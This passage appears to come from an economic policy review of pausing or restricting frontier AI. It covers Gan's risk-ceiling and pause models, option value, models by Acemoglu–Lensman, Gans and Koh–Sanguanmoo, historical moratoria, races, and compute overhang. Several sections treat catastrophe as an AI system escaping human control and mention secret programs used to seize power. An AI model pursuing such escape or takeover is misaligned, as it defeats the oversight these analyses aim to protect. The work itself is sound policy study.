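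More productive research can also make extra time less valuable, as it does in the waiting rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper about competing companies, finds that making safety research 10 percent more productive lowers the value of one more month of delay by only 2 percent if companies use half their computing power to make models more capable. The value falls by 33 percent if they have already agreed to go much more slowly, because there is less danger left for the extra research to remove.

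### Fixing the risk or fixing the delay

A government that doesn't know how productive safety research is can't promise both a low risk and a short delay. Gan compares a risk ceiling with a pause of fixed length. The ceiling limits the hazard per month, and companies have to slow down whenever they would exceed it. This fixes the risk, but the delay depends on how quickly safety research succeeds. With the pause, everyone knows when it will end but not how much safer the technology will be by then.

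Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on estimates by the AI Futures Project. It starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A rival would need about a year to catch up with the leading companies if they stopped, so no advance may be delayed by more than 12 months. The ceiling limits the hazard to about 5 percent per month for three leading companies combined.

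Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At Gan's baseline productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if companies use all their computing power for safety. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months, and companies have 30 months (the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay). If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the baseline, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

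One policy keeps both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the baseline. For the first year, companies stop improving their models and use all their computing power for safety research. They then follow their original development plan a year late. By then they have four times as much computing power, so development that would have used half of their computing power a year earlier uses an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research. Gan doesn't know whether any policy works when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the baseline.

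With productivity at 69 percent of the baseline, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received. The loss would feel larger at the time, because customers would get no AI services at all for the first two and a half years. The shutdown of Fable 5, by comparison, lasted less than three weeks. The five-year loss is only 13 percent because AI services become much more valuable in the later years.

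Customers lose less if the government can be confident that research is more productive. If it can rule out productivity below the baseline, companies need only seven and a half months of pure safety research, after which they can serve customers while they resume development. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the value of their services over five years, though they still lose about half over the first two years. The remaining risk is again about 8 percent.

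Some of the reduction in risk requires no delay. A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while development continues at full speed. If most of the extra research comes early, when it can protect every later model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The remaining risk is enormous, but the result shows that more safety research and slower development are partly separate choices.

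If safety research is half as productive as the baseline, keeping the ceiling would take 25 months of delay instead of 12, and at a quarter of the baseline it would take 52. By contrast, a 12-month pause that moves computing power into safety research would still delay AI by no more than a year, but its benefit could vary widely. Gan finds that such a pause could lower the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points across ten different assumptions about how safety research works.

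If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, no better than going at full speed. The first policy does much better because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A ceiling is harder to enforce than a pause, because inspectors can check whether a company is training a new model but can't directly observe its monthly chance of causing a catastrophe.

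Gan's numbers are based on judgments, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year that a rival would need to catch up all come from the AI Futures Project. The project also estimates that letting outside assessors cap each company's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan derives the baseline productivity from this estimate by treating the cap as a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan also mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk much lower, at 5 to 10 percent.

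If a government tightens the ceiling in proportion to a lower starting risk, the productivity it needs to assume doesn't change, but the starting risk does affect whether the policy is worthwhile. Losing AI services for two and a half years is easier to justify if the policy removes most of a 75 percent risk than if it removes most of a 5 percent risk. Gan reports the lost services and the reduced risk separately and doesn't say how large a loss of services a given reduction in risk would justify.

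### When a pause comes too late

Gan also finds that the value of a pause depends heavily on when it begins. At full speed, three quarters of the danger in his scenario comes in the last three months, when models are most capable and improving fastest. A pause near the end is less valuable than an earlier one because it leaves people exposed to a very dangerous model instead of a fairly safe one, and because little development remains for the new safety research to make safer.

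In the scenario, a 12-month pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk of catastrophe if researchers learn nothing from it. An earlier pause can lower the risk even without learning, because companies gain computing power while they wait, then pass through the dangerous later stages more quickly and spend less time exposed to each model. A pause at the very start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points this way. Gan warns that the benefit could disappear if faster advances are more dangerous in themselves, a worry known as compute overhang.

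If researchers do learn during the pause, it can start later and still help. The latest start that helps is about month 15 if companies give all their computing power to customers and learn at half the usual rate, and nearly month 17 if they move the computing power they were using for development into safety research.

The same problem can affect a risk ceiling, which slows companies only when they are about to exceed it. By then, the existing model may already be dangerous. When Gan adjusts the ceiling to cause exactly a year's delay under each of the ten assumptions about safety research, the ceiling's effect on the probability of catastrophe ranges from a decrease of 74 percentage points to an increase of 24 percentage points.

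These results seem to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late, and Gan tests his reasoning. If safety research is equally productive at every stage, the best time for a 12-month pause is the beginning, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful for later models, the best starting date moves to about month 9. Even under these assumptions, which favor waiting, the gain is small. Starting in month 9 leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for starting at once.

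The two models also differ on how dangerous it is to hold a nearly finished system. Bostrom's pause comes after developers have built the system and before they use it widely, and most versions of his model add no danger from keeping it. In Gan's full-speed scenario, staying at the hazard level reached just before the end for one month would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's late pause may be the most useful one if developers can securely contain such a system, but otherwise they need to pause before they build it.

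## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting to learn

Time spent on safety research can make a dangerous system less dangerous. Waiting may also reveal whether the system was dangerous at all. That knowledge helps only if the decision can still be changed, so economists who study the value of waiting pay special attention to irreversible steps.

### Option value

The idea comes from two 1974 papers on environmental decisions. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests, and Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the same kind of problem. A government that leaves a forest standing can still build the road later, but if it cuts the forest down, it can't undo the decision, even if people turn out to value the forest far more than it expected.

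A simple cost-benefit analysis replaces the forest's unknown future value with an average. Henry proved that a government using this method takes irreversible steps too often, even if it is indifferent to risk, because the average doesn't account for what the government will learn before it next has to decide. Option value is the extra worth of keeping the choice open until then.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea with a tract of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. If the planner leaves the land alone in the first period, then

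option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where P and D are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing it, and E means the probability-weighted average. The first term is what the planner gets by learning the facts and then choosing the better use. The second is what the planner gets by choosing the use that looks better on average. Option value is never negative, because a planner who learns the facts is free to ignore them.

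The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system. Suppose a system would bring 2 units of benefit per period if it is safe and a single loss of 100 units if it is harmful. There are two periods, the chance of harm is 3 percent, and nobody can withdraw the system after its release. Deploying it now is worth

0.97 × (2 + 2) − 0.03 × 100 = 0.88

If the government waits one period and learns the truth, it releases the system only if it is safe. It loses one period of benefits but avoids the danger, so waiting is worth

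0.97 × 2 = 1.94

If waiting teaches nothing, the government faces the same 3 percent risk in the second period with only one period of benefits left. Releasing the system then would be worth 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 100 = −1.06, so a government that had waited would do better never to release it, which is worth 0. Deploying now is worth more than that, so it is better than waiting.

The case for delay depends on what people learn by waiting, because the possible loss is equally large and permanent even if they learn nothing. Fisher makes the same point about land, where postponing a project has value only because the planner learns something in the meantime.

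Real tests are imperfect. If waiting exposes a harmful system with probability q and never raises a false alarm, it is worth 1.94 − 3 × (1 − q), or 0 if that number is negative. In this example, a delay is justified only if this value is more than 0.88, which requires q to be above about 65 percent.

If the chance of harm is below about 2 percent, the government should deploy now even if waiting would reveal everything, because the benefits lost by waiting outweigh the expected harm avoided. If the chance is above about 3.8 percent, the government shouldn't deploy without learning more. Between those figures, whether to deploy now can depend entirely on how much the government would learn by waiting.

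A positive option value is not enough to justify waiting. By Fisher's formula, the option value in the example is the full 1.94, but the government gains only 1.06 by waiting, since it could get 0.88 by deploying now. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain that option value measures what information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait.

They illustrate it with a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which might let breeders develop corn that grows back every year. Developing the land where it grows would have wiped the plant out. In their partly hypothetical calculation, the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value is still $328 million, so development is worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by at least that much.

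Fisher and Hanemann assume that what people learn doesn't depend on whether they develop the land. Their earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), calls this "independent learning". This assumption is reasonable for the corn, because botanists learn about a plant by studying it, and bulldozing its habitat would teach them nothing. Economists disagree about whether it is reasonable for AI.

Apart from that assumption, the basic result holds up well. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that people in an experiment chose options that were less irreversible when they expected more information, as Henry predicted. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the result also holds widely when people can choose how much to invest, rather than only all or nothing, and that the real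 exceptions are rather special cases.

Learning during the two-year pause could make it more valuable than the table of futures shows. In the table, training resumes after two years whatever researchers have found, so the catastrophe in future D (catastrophe either way) still happens. If researchers recognized the danger during the pause, and the authority extended it until they had solved the problem, the payoff in D could rise from 1 unit to nearly 100, less the loss from the extra delay. Each 10 percentage points of probability that this would happen adds at most half a unit to the pause's expected value. Recognizing future B (AI is powerful and safe) after one year would be less valuable, because ending the pause early would save only 1 unit in that future, which adds at most 0.45 to the expected value.

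### When no news is good news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

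Society learns just by watching. As long as no disaster has happened, people become more confident that none will, which Acemoglu and Lensman sum up as "no news is good news". The chance μ that there will ever be a disaster changes over time at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one. They start μ at 20 percent and set λ at 5 percent, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, μ is down to about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent.

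A sector should switch when its gain from the new technology this year is greater than its expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the yearly chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot switch back and by the harm it suffers if it can't. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and adoption speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

In their example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, half the sectors get stuck, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60 years.

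A better technology should spread more slowly because its harms grow along with its abilities, and because a short delay loses only a small part of the total when future output grows quickly compared with the discount rate. By the paper's formula, the first sectors should still adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about 9 years compared with about 18 for the slower one, and the order reverses only later. In sectors where the harm is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement always favors faster adoption.

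These long delays depend on modest assumptions about AI's benefits. The model assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so waiting forgoes no benefit at first. It also works only if the new technology improves at a rate below the discount rate, 4 percent in the example. Sytsma's scenario in which AI can replace human workers has growth of 5.8 percent a year, which is too fast for the model at that discount rate.

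The larger problem with applying the model to a pause is its assumption that the disaster is just as likely to become known if no sector has switched. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widely used. But if everyone stopped training more capable AI for two years, the absence of a disaster would be weak evidence that more capable AI is safe. Researchers would have to learn whether it is safe from experiments on existing models.

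Acemoglu and Lensman recommend holding back some sectors more than others. Companies bear only part of the harm they cause, so they adopt the technology too quickly and sometimes start with the wrong sectors. For instance, a social media company might profit from disinformation that damages democracy. One remedy is a deployment limit that keeps the technology out of the riskiest sectors until a disaster looks unlikely, while low-risk sectors use it freely.

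### Learning from use

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and often gets the opposite answer. He thinks people discover many of AI's harms only by using it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot answers questions correctly, but they can't easily find out there how a school system will change once every student has one.

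Gans's model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b per period, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Both grow in proportion to how widely people use it. The more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the chance of discovering harm doesn't depend on use.

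If people can stop using AI when they discover harm, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where μ is the chance of harm and δ is how much the second period counts compared with the first. The last term is the reward for learning, because people keep using AI only if it proves safe.

The table applies his model with b = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.9, assuming that a laboratory would catch half of all harmful systems. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 10 percent. Each entry is the share of possible adoption that should take place in the first period.

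| How people learn | Can they stop using AI? | 8% chance of harm | 11% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 65% | 44% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

When the chance of harm is 11 percent, learning from use changes the decision from no adoption to full adoption if people can stop later. If they can't, learning from use leads to partial adoption whether the chance of harm is 8 or 11 percent. Laboratory learning never speeds up first-period adoption, and it delays all adoption when the chance of harm is 8 percent and people can't stop later.

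Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that gradual adoption makes sense when people can't reverse it, at least for someone who expects AI to be worth having. They disagree about whether a pause would produce any evidence. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans proposes small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

A small trial works only if it limits the damage as well as the benefits. The system in the earlier example has a 3 percent chance of causing a loss of 100. If a trial with a tenth of its users would reveal whether it causes that loss, and the loss during the trial would also be a tenth as large, the trial is worth 0.97 × (0.2 + 2) − 0.03 × 10 = 1.83. That is nearly as much as waiting and learning everything is worth, and about twice as much as full deployment now. But if even a small trial can cause the whole loss, it is worth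 0.97 × 2.2 − 0.03 × 100 = −0.87, which is worse than never deploying the system.

Misinformation and job losses grow with the number of users, so Gans's argument applies well to them. But a system that escapes human control could do as much harm after a trial with a thousand users as after a worldwide release. Gans recognizes this difference and says his paper is mainly about harms similar to those of earlier information technology. His argument is therefore a poor reason to hurry toward a system that could cause a catastrophe on its first use.

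Laboratory tests also have limits. OpenAI's tests of its model Astra, for example, were inconclusive. If a laboratory's tests catch few dangerous systems, waiting for the results has little value. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari's (2026) model of how companies adopt AI, running a pilot is likewise better than waiting only if the company learns enough to cover the pilot's cost.

People may also find it harder to stop using AI than they expect. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models workers who copy their more successful colleagues and lose skills as they rely on AI. In the model, a period of low AI prices can leave a population dependent on AI even after prices return to normal. The Italian programmers who lost ChatGPT in 2023 recovered within days, but people who had never learned to work without AI would have more trouble adapting.

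### A speed limit that responds to evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, by developing or deploying it further, and can't scale back down. Both scaling and the passage of time reveal information, and some harms may appear only after the technology has been in use for long enough.

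The technology is either good or bad for society. The company gets a larger share of the gains than of the harms, so it tends to take more risk than society would want. It may also know more about the technology than the regulator does, and the regulator doesn't know how much more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. It raises the cap if the evidence is good and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The company may stay below the cap and pays no tax for approaching it.

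They prove that no other rule gives a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however strongly it favors risk. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than choosing the path itself, and the cap achieves this if the company scales as far as the cap allows. If the company knows more, it may choose to scale more slowly. The company is more eager for the gains than society is, so anything that makes it hold back would also give society a reason to hold back. Slower scaling therefore never leaves society worse off on average than following the cap exactly.

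When the technology has only a finite number of possible levels, the cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to replace it partway through. Other rules may do equally well in the worst case at the start, but the regulator would later want to change them. Companies that expected a change might alter their behavior to influence the new rule.

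The guarantee protects against uncertainty about the company, but the regulator must still estimate the probability that the technology is bad. If it estimates 1 percent when the true probability is 20 percent, it will set the cap too high. The model also has only one company, which always obeys the cap. Rivals that the regulator can't control would weaken the result.

The three models lead to different policies partly because they assume different kinds of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman favor waiting because in their model people learn about the danger just by letting time pass. Gans favors use because in his model people learn about the danger only by using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning, and their regulator raises its cap quickly or slowly depending on which kind is more productive. The cap stays at zero for a while if waiting teaches a lot and the first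 step is dangerous, but it starts higher if small steps are safe and waiting teaches little.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on "giant AI experiments" looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a lot from building them. But a good outcome is weak evidence that a risk was worth taking. In the two-period example, the system turns out fine 97 times in 100, even when waiting would have been wiser. Amodei had a stronger reason for rejecting a pause in 2023, which was that people could learn too little from the models of the time.

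### Whether a restriction can be undone

Restrictions can do permanent harm, though the argument for them treats a catastrophe as permanent and a restriction as temporary. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, points out that the costs of a policy, like the damage it prevents, can be irreversible. One example is money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet.

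Deaths during a delay are the most serious irreversible harm from pausing AI. But a government can still lift the pause after two years, whereas human extinction would leave nobody any choices. Option value measures only the loss of future choices, so these deaths belong with the ordinary harms of waiting.

Counting the lives that safe AI would save can still reverse the result in the two-period example. If those lives raise the value of each period of benefits from 2 units to more than about 3.1, the government should deploy now, even if waiting would reveal whether AI is safe.

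A restriction can also last longer than anyone intended. Officials may fear blame for an accident more than blame for a delayed cure, because its victims are easier to identify. Companies that profit from a restriction will lobby to keep it. By the time it ends, investors and skilled workers may have moved elsewhere. Koh and Sanguanmoo's time-consistent rule doesn't solve this problem, because they assume a regulator who cares only about society's welfare.

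Even a small chance that a restriction becomes permanent can outweigh the value of waiting. Suppose the benefits of safe AI last for 50 periods instead of two, so that losing them all would be as bad as the catastrophe. Deploying now is worth 0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 100 = 94. Waiting one period to learn whether AI is safe is worth 0.97 × 98, or about 95.1, if the government lifts the restriction when it is. A chance of just over 1 percent that the government never lifts it would cancel the gain. The two-year pause in the table of futures averts more danger, so if it could not backfire, it would take about a 10 percent chance of permanence to cancel its gain.

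### How long earlier restrictions lasted

Earlier restrictions on science and technology give some idea of how often temporary limits stay temporary.

| Restriction | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | 3 years, 2 months |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | President ordered repeal in June 2025 | About 52 years |
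| New nuclear plants in West Virginia | 1996 | 2022 | 26 years |
| New nuclear plants in California | 1976 | Still in force in 2025 | At least 49 years |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some of these experiments would have put genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years. By 1982, American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by modified bacteria.

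This is the most encouraging case for supporters of a pause. The moratorium covered a short list of experiments, and its organizers had already planned a conference to decide what should follow. The seven months gave scientists time to agree on precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, but didn't show that the research was safe. Much of the reassurance came later, from experiments under those precautions. The history fits Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which combines both forms of learning, better than a model with only one.

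The gain-of-function pause was slower, and it ended without settling the question that prompted it. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious in mammals. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board reported in May 2016, but the pause continued for another 19 months, until a system for reviewing dangerous proposals one at a time replaced it. Scientists still disagreed about whether the research was worth the risk, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding.

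The ban on supersonic flight shows how a restriction can keep people from producing the evidence that might end it. The Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land in 1973 because of the noise of sonic booms. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so a quieter supersonic plane would also have been illegal, and manufacturers had little reason to develop one. Supersonic flights were also expensive and burned a lot of fuel, so airlines might have offered few of them even without the ban, and we can't infer how much people lost from how long it lasted.

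A ban on training more capable AI could have the same effect, since nobody could use a more capable model to show that such models are safe. The plan for a hardwired pause partly avoids this by letting scientists train models at internationally supervised sites.

California's nuclear law shows how a condition for ending a restriction can prolong it. In 1976, the state banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. It still has no permanent disposal site, so the ban has lasted for decades. A rule that paused AI "until it is proven safe" could last just as long if nobody agreed on what would count as proof.

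Germany's nuclear policy shows how deaths can accumulate without creating much pressure for change. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany shut eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the early closures led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced much of the lost electricity. No doctor could say which patients would have lived if the reactors had stayed open. If AI development were paused, people who died of diseases that AI might have cured would be just as hard to identify.

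These cases are too few and too varied to estimate the probability that an AI pause would become permanent. Still, the two short restrictions applied to small groups of researchers who wanted to resume their work and could negotiate directly with the people setting the rules. AI companies have much more money and political influence than molecular biologists had in 1974, so they would probably push harder to end a pause. But an international pause would be more difficult to lift because several governments would have to agree that the danger had passed, and a country that was behind in AI might prefer to keep the pause.

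The cases also can't show whether an AI pause would prevent a catastrophe. The catastrophe people feared from recombinant DNA never happened, even in the five decades of research since the moratorium, so the moratorium probably averted little, though the people who called for it in 1974 could not have known that.

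## Futures in which a restriction makes things worse

The fifth premise of the argument for restriction is that a restriction creates no danger comparable to the one it prevents. The calculation that gave the two-year pause a gain of 4.99 units took this for granted by leaving out future E, in which the pause itself causes the catastrophe. With future E back in the table, at a probability of 4 percent, the expected value of the pause is

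0.40 × (−0.2) + 0.45 × (−2) + 0.06 × 100 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × (−100) = 1.07

The pause is still better than no restriction, but a 4 percent chance of backfiring removes almost four fifths of its benefit. If the probability of future E rose to just over 5 percent and that of future B (AI is powerful and safe) fell by the same amount, the pause would have no benefit.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Four come from the campaign. For example, activists might turn violent, or AI companies might unite against safety researchers. These could happen even if no government ordered a pause, so they are a reason to campaign carefully but matter little to whether a pause would work. A few others, such as a recession or useless paperwork, are ordinary harms, and the rest could contribute to a catastrophe.

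Such a mechanism can lower the value of the pause in two ways. If AI would have gone well without the pause, the mechanism moves probability from future B to future E, and each percentage point moved lowers the pause's value by 0.98 units. If AI would have ended in catastrophe without the pause, the mechanism stops the pause from preventing it. This moves probability from future C (avertable catastrophe) to future D (catastrophe either way), and each point moved lowers the pause's value by 0.99 units.

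### A less careful rival takes the lead

When careful developers stop, a less careful one may overtake them. This causes a new catastrophe only if the rival catches up in time and builds something more dangerous than the careful developers would have built.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, shows how the fear of being overtaken can make two countries rush even when both would be better off waiting. They are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

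first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a country goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose the prize is 10, the cost is 1, the loss is 100 and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Going first is worth −13 and going second is worth −20, so each country wants to go first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If the loss were 1,000, the payoffs would be −193 and −200, and going first would still be better by 7.

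Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss, which in this example runs from 1.25 to 26.25. Holding back offers no protection in Tan's race, unlike in nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival also fears retaliation. Under deterrence, a worse war is therefore a stronger reason to hold back.

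The problem gets worse if each country thinks its own system is safer. If a country thinks it has an 80 percent chance of success and its rival has a 70 percent chance, going second is worth −30, and the advantage of going first grows from 7 to 17. That increase of 10 is proportional to the loss from a catastrophe, so the people who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to race. Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies, including Amodei.

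Tan suggests two remedies. The winner could promise to share the prize, but in this example the loser would need nearly 49 percent of it before the suicide region disappeared. Or whoever deploys first could be liable for a catastrophe, with money set aside in advance because nobody could collect it afterward. In a winner-takes-all race, the liability would have to be as large as the catastrophe itself, more than any country could post. (Tan's own formula gives a liability of zero in this case, which contradicts the rest of the model.)

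The result depends on the assumption that waiting changes only who wins. If one country's pause persuaded the other to slow down, or if its safety research made the rival's system safer too, waiting would lower the danger and the losses would no longer cancel. Tan thinks voluntary agreements are unlikely to achieve this because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Inspections would help while both countries were far from deployment, but near the end, a country that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

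### Work that moves out of sight

A pause may drive AI development to countries that refuse to take part, or into secret programs. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security would move work from companies to the military, which might put more effort into weapons and less into safety, with less public oversight. A small group controlling such a program could also use it to seize power.

The main reply is that large training runs need data centers full of chips, which inspectors can count. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would declare their computing power, and training would happen only in audited data centers, including military ones. This answers the worry for an international pause that covers the military, but not for a national pause that exempts it, which is probably easier to pass. Inspections would also become less reliable if better methods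 let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips.

### Compute overhang

If a restriction halts only training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep inventing better methods. When the halt ends, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once, and AI could improve suddenly. Researchers call the unused capacity a compute overhang.

Gan (2026) models the size of the jump in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his model, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, but research speed grows only with the square root of computing power. A two-year pause therefore leaves developers with 16 times as much computing power and four times the research speed. The 18-month stretch of development in Gan's scenario would take only about six and a half months after the pause, so the two-year pause delays the end of this stretch by only about 12 and a half months.

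Faster progress after a pause reduces both the harm done by the delay and the time available to prevent a catastrophe. It also shortens people's exposure to each system. But Bostrom emphasizes that people would then have no chance to adapt to weaker systems before much stronger ones arrived, a danger Gan's model leaves out. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until a home computer can run a dangerous model, and no government can control it.

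A government can reduce the overhang by limiting chip production, as the plan for a hardwired pause would do, or by making companies restart gradually. Companies might also order fewer chips if they couldn't train new models, whereas Gan assumes their computing power keeps growing at the same rate. A shorter pause also creates less of a problem, since research would be only about 1.4 times as fast after a six-month pause.

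### Lost defenses and other dangers

Better AI could find flaws in software before criminals do, or help design a vaccine against an engineered virus. A pause makes people face the dangers of today's AI for longer without that help. But better AI also helps attackers. A pause that everyone obeyed would stop both sides from getting stronger models, so defenders would be worse off only if they stood to gain more from those models than attackers did. A pause that attackers could evade would be more dangerous. Deployment limits can also hurt defenders, by taking away tools they already use. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June took the model away from people using it to secure their software, as well as from anyone who might misuse it.

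A pause also prolongs exposure to other risks, such as nuclear war, that AI might reduce. Suppose these risks have a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a loss as large as an AI catastrophe, and safe AI would eliminate them. In future B, a two-year pause then adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, which reduces its expected value by 0.45 × 0.002 × 100 = 0.09 units. The yearly chance would have to be about 1.2 percent to cancel the pause's gain of 1.07 units. Someone who thinks the risk is that high has a good reason to oppose a pause, but few people who worry about losing defenses estimate it.

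### Enforcement and power

A government needs the power to inspect computers and punish cheating if it is to enforce a pause. Bostrom worries that these powers could push the world toward totalitarianism, especially under a global ban. Looser enforcement would avoid that danger but leave AI development to the countries and secret programs that broke the rules.

The power needed to enforce a restriction depends on what inspectors have to watch. Bostrom describes an arrangement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that the biggest AI data centers are idle. That would give governments little new power over ordinary people. A permanent ban on research into better methods would be much more intrusive, because researchers can do that work on a laptop.

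Racing can concentrate power too. If Tan is right that the winner takes everything, then even without a pause, one country or company could end up dominating the rest of the world. The fear of tyranny is therefore a reason to limit how governments enforce a pause, but it isn't clearly a reason to reject one.

### A pause that comes too early

If a pause comes before the danger is visible, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Bostrom thinks unheeded warnings can have a similar effect if no catastrophe follows, because they discredit the people who gave them.

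The failed call for a pause in 2023 is weak evidence against the worry that a pointless early pause would make a later one harder to accept. In September 2026, the leaders of several of the largest AI companies supported Amodei's call to slow down, so the earlier failure hadn't made the idea unacceptable to them. But the 2023 call was ignored, while an actual pause would have delayed products and disappointed investors for no visible benefit. The risk of a pointless early pause is a reason to explain in advance what researchers should learn from it, so that people can judge whether it worked.

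### One-sided and mutual pauses

Most of these dangers depend on who takes part. Bostrom finds the simplest kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a company that is ahead uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, though that may take only a few months.

Gan estimates how long a whole country could pause alone. In his example, the leader is six months ahead, yet a follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The reason is that the follower makes much of its progress by copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model,

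catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the amount of progress from copying, relative to the follower's own research, when the leader stops. If copying closes 13 percent of the gap each month and starts out 3.9 times as productive as the follower's own research, the catch-up time is about 12 months.

In Gan's main example, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, so if the leader alone paused for two years, the follower would overtake it halfway through. A strong rival may need less time, because the example assumes that the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, and no need to copy, would catch up in 4.4 months.

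The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. The figures are based on the AI Futures Project's high estimate of the danger and on the assumption that countries that pause use the time for safety research.

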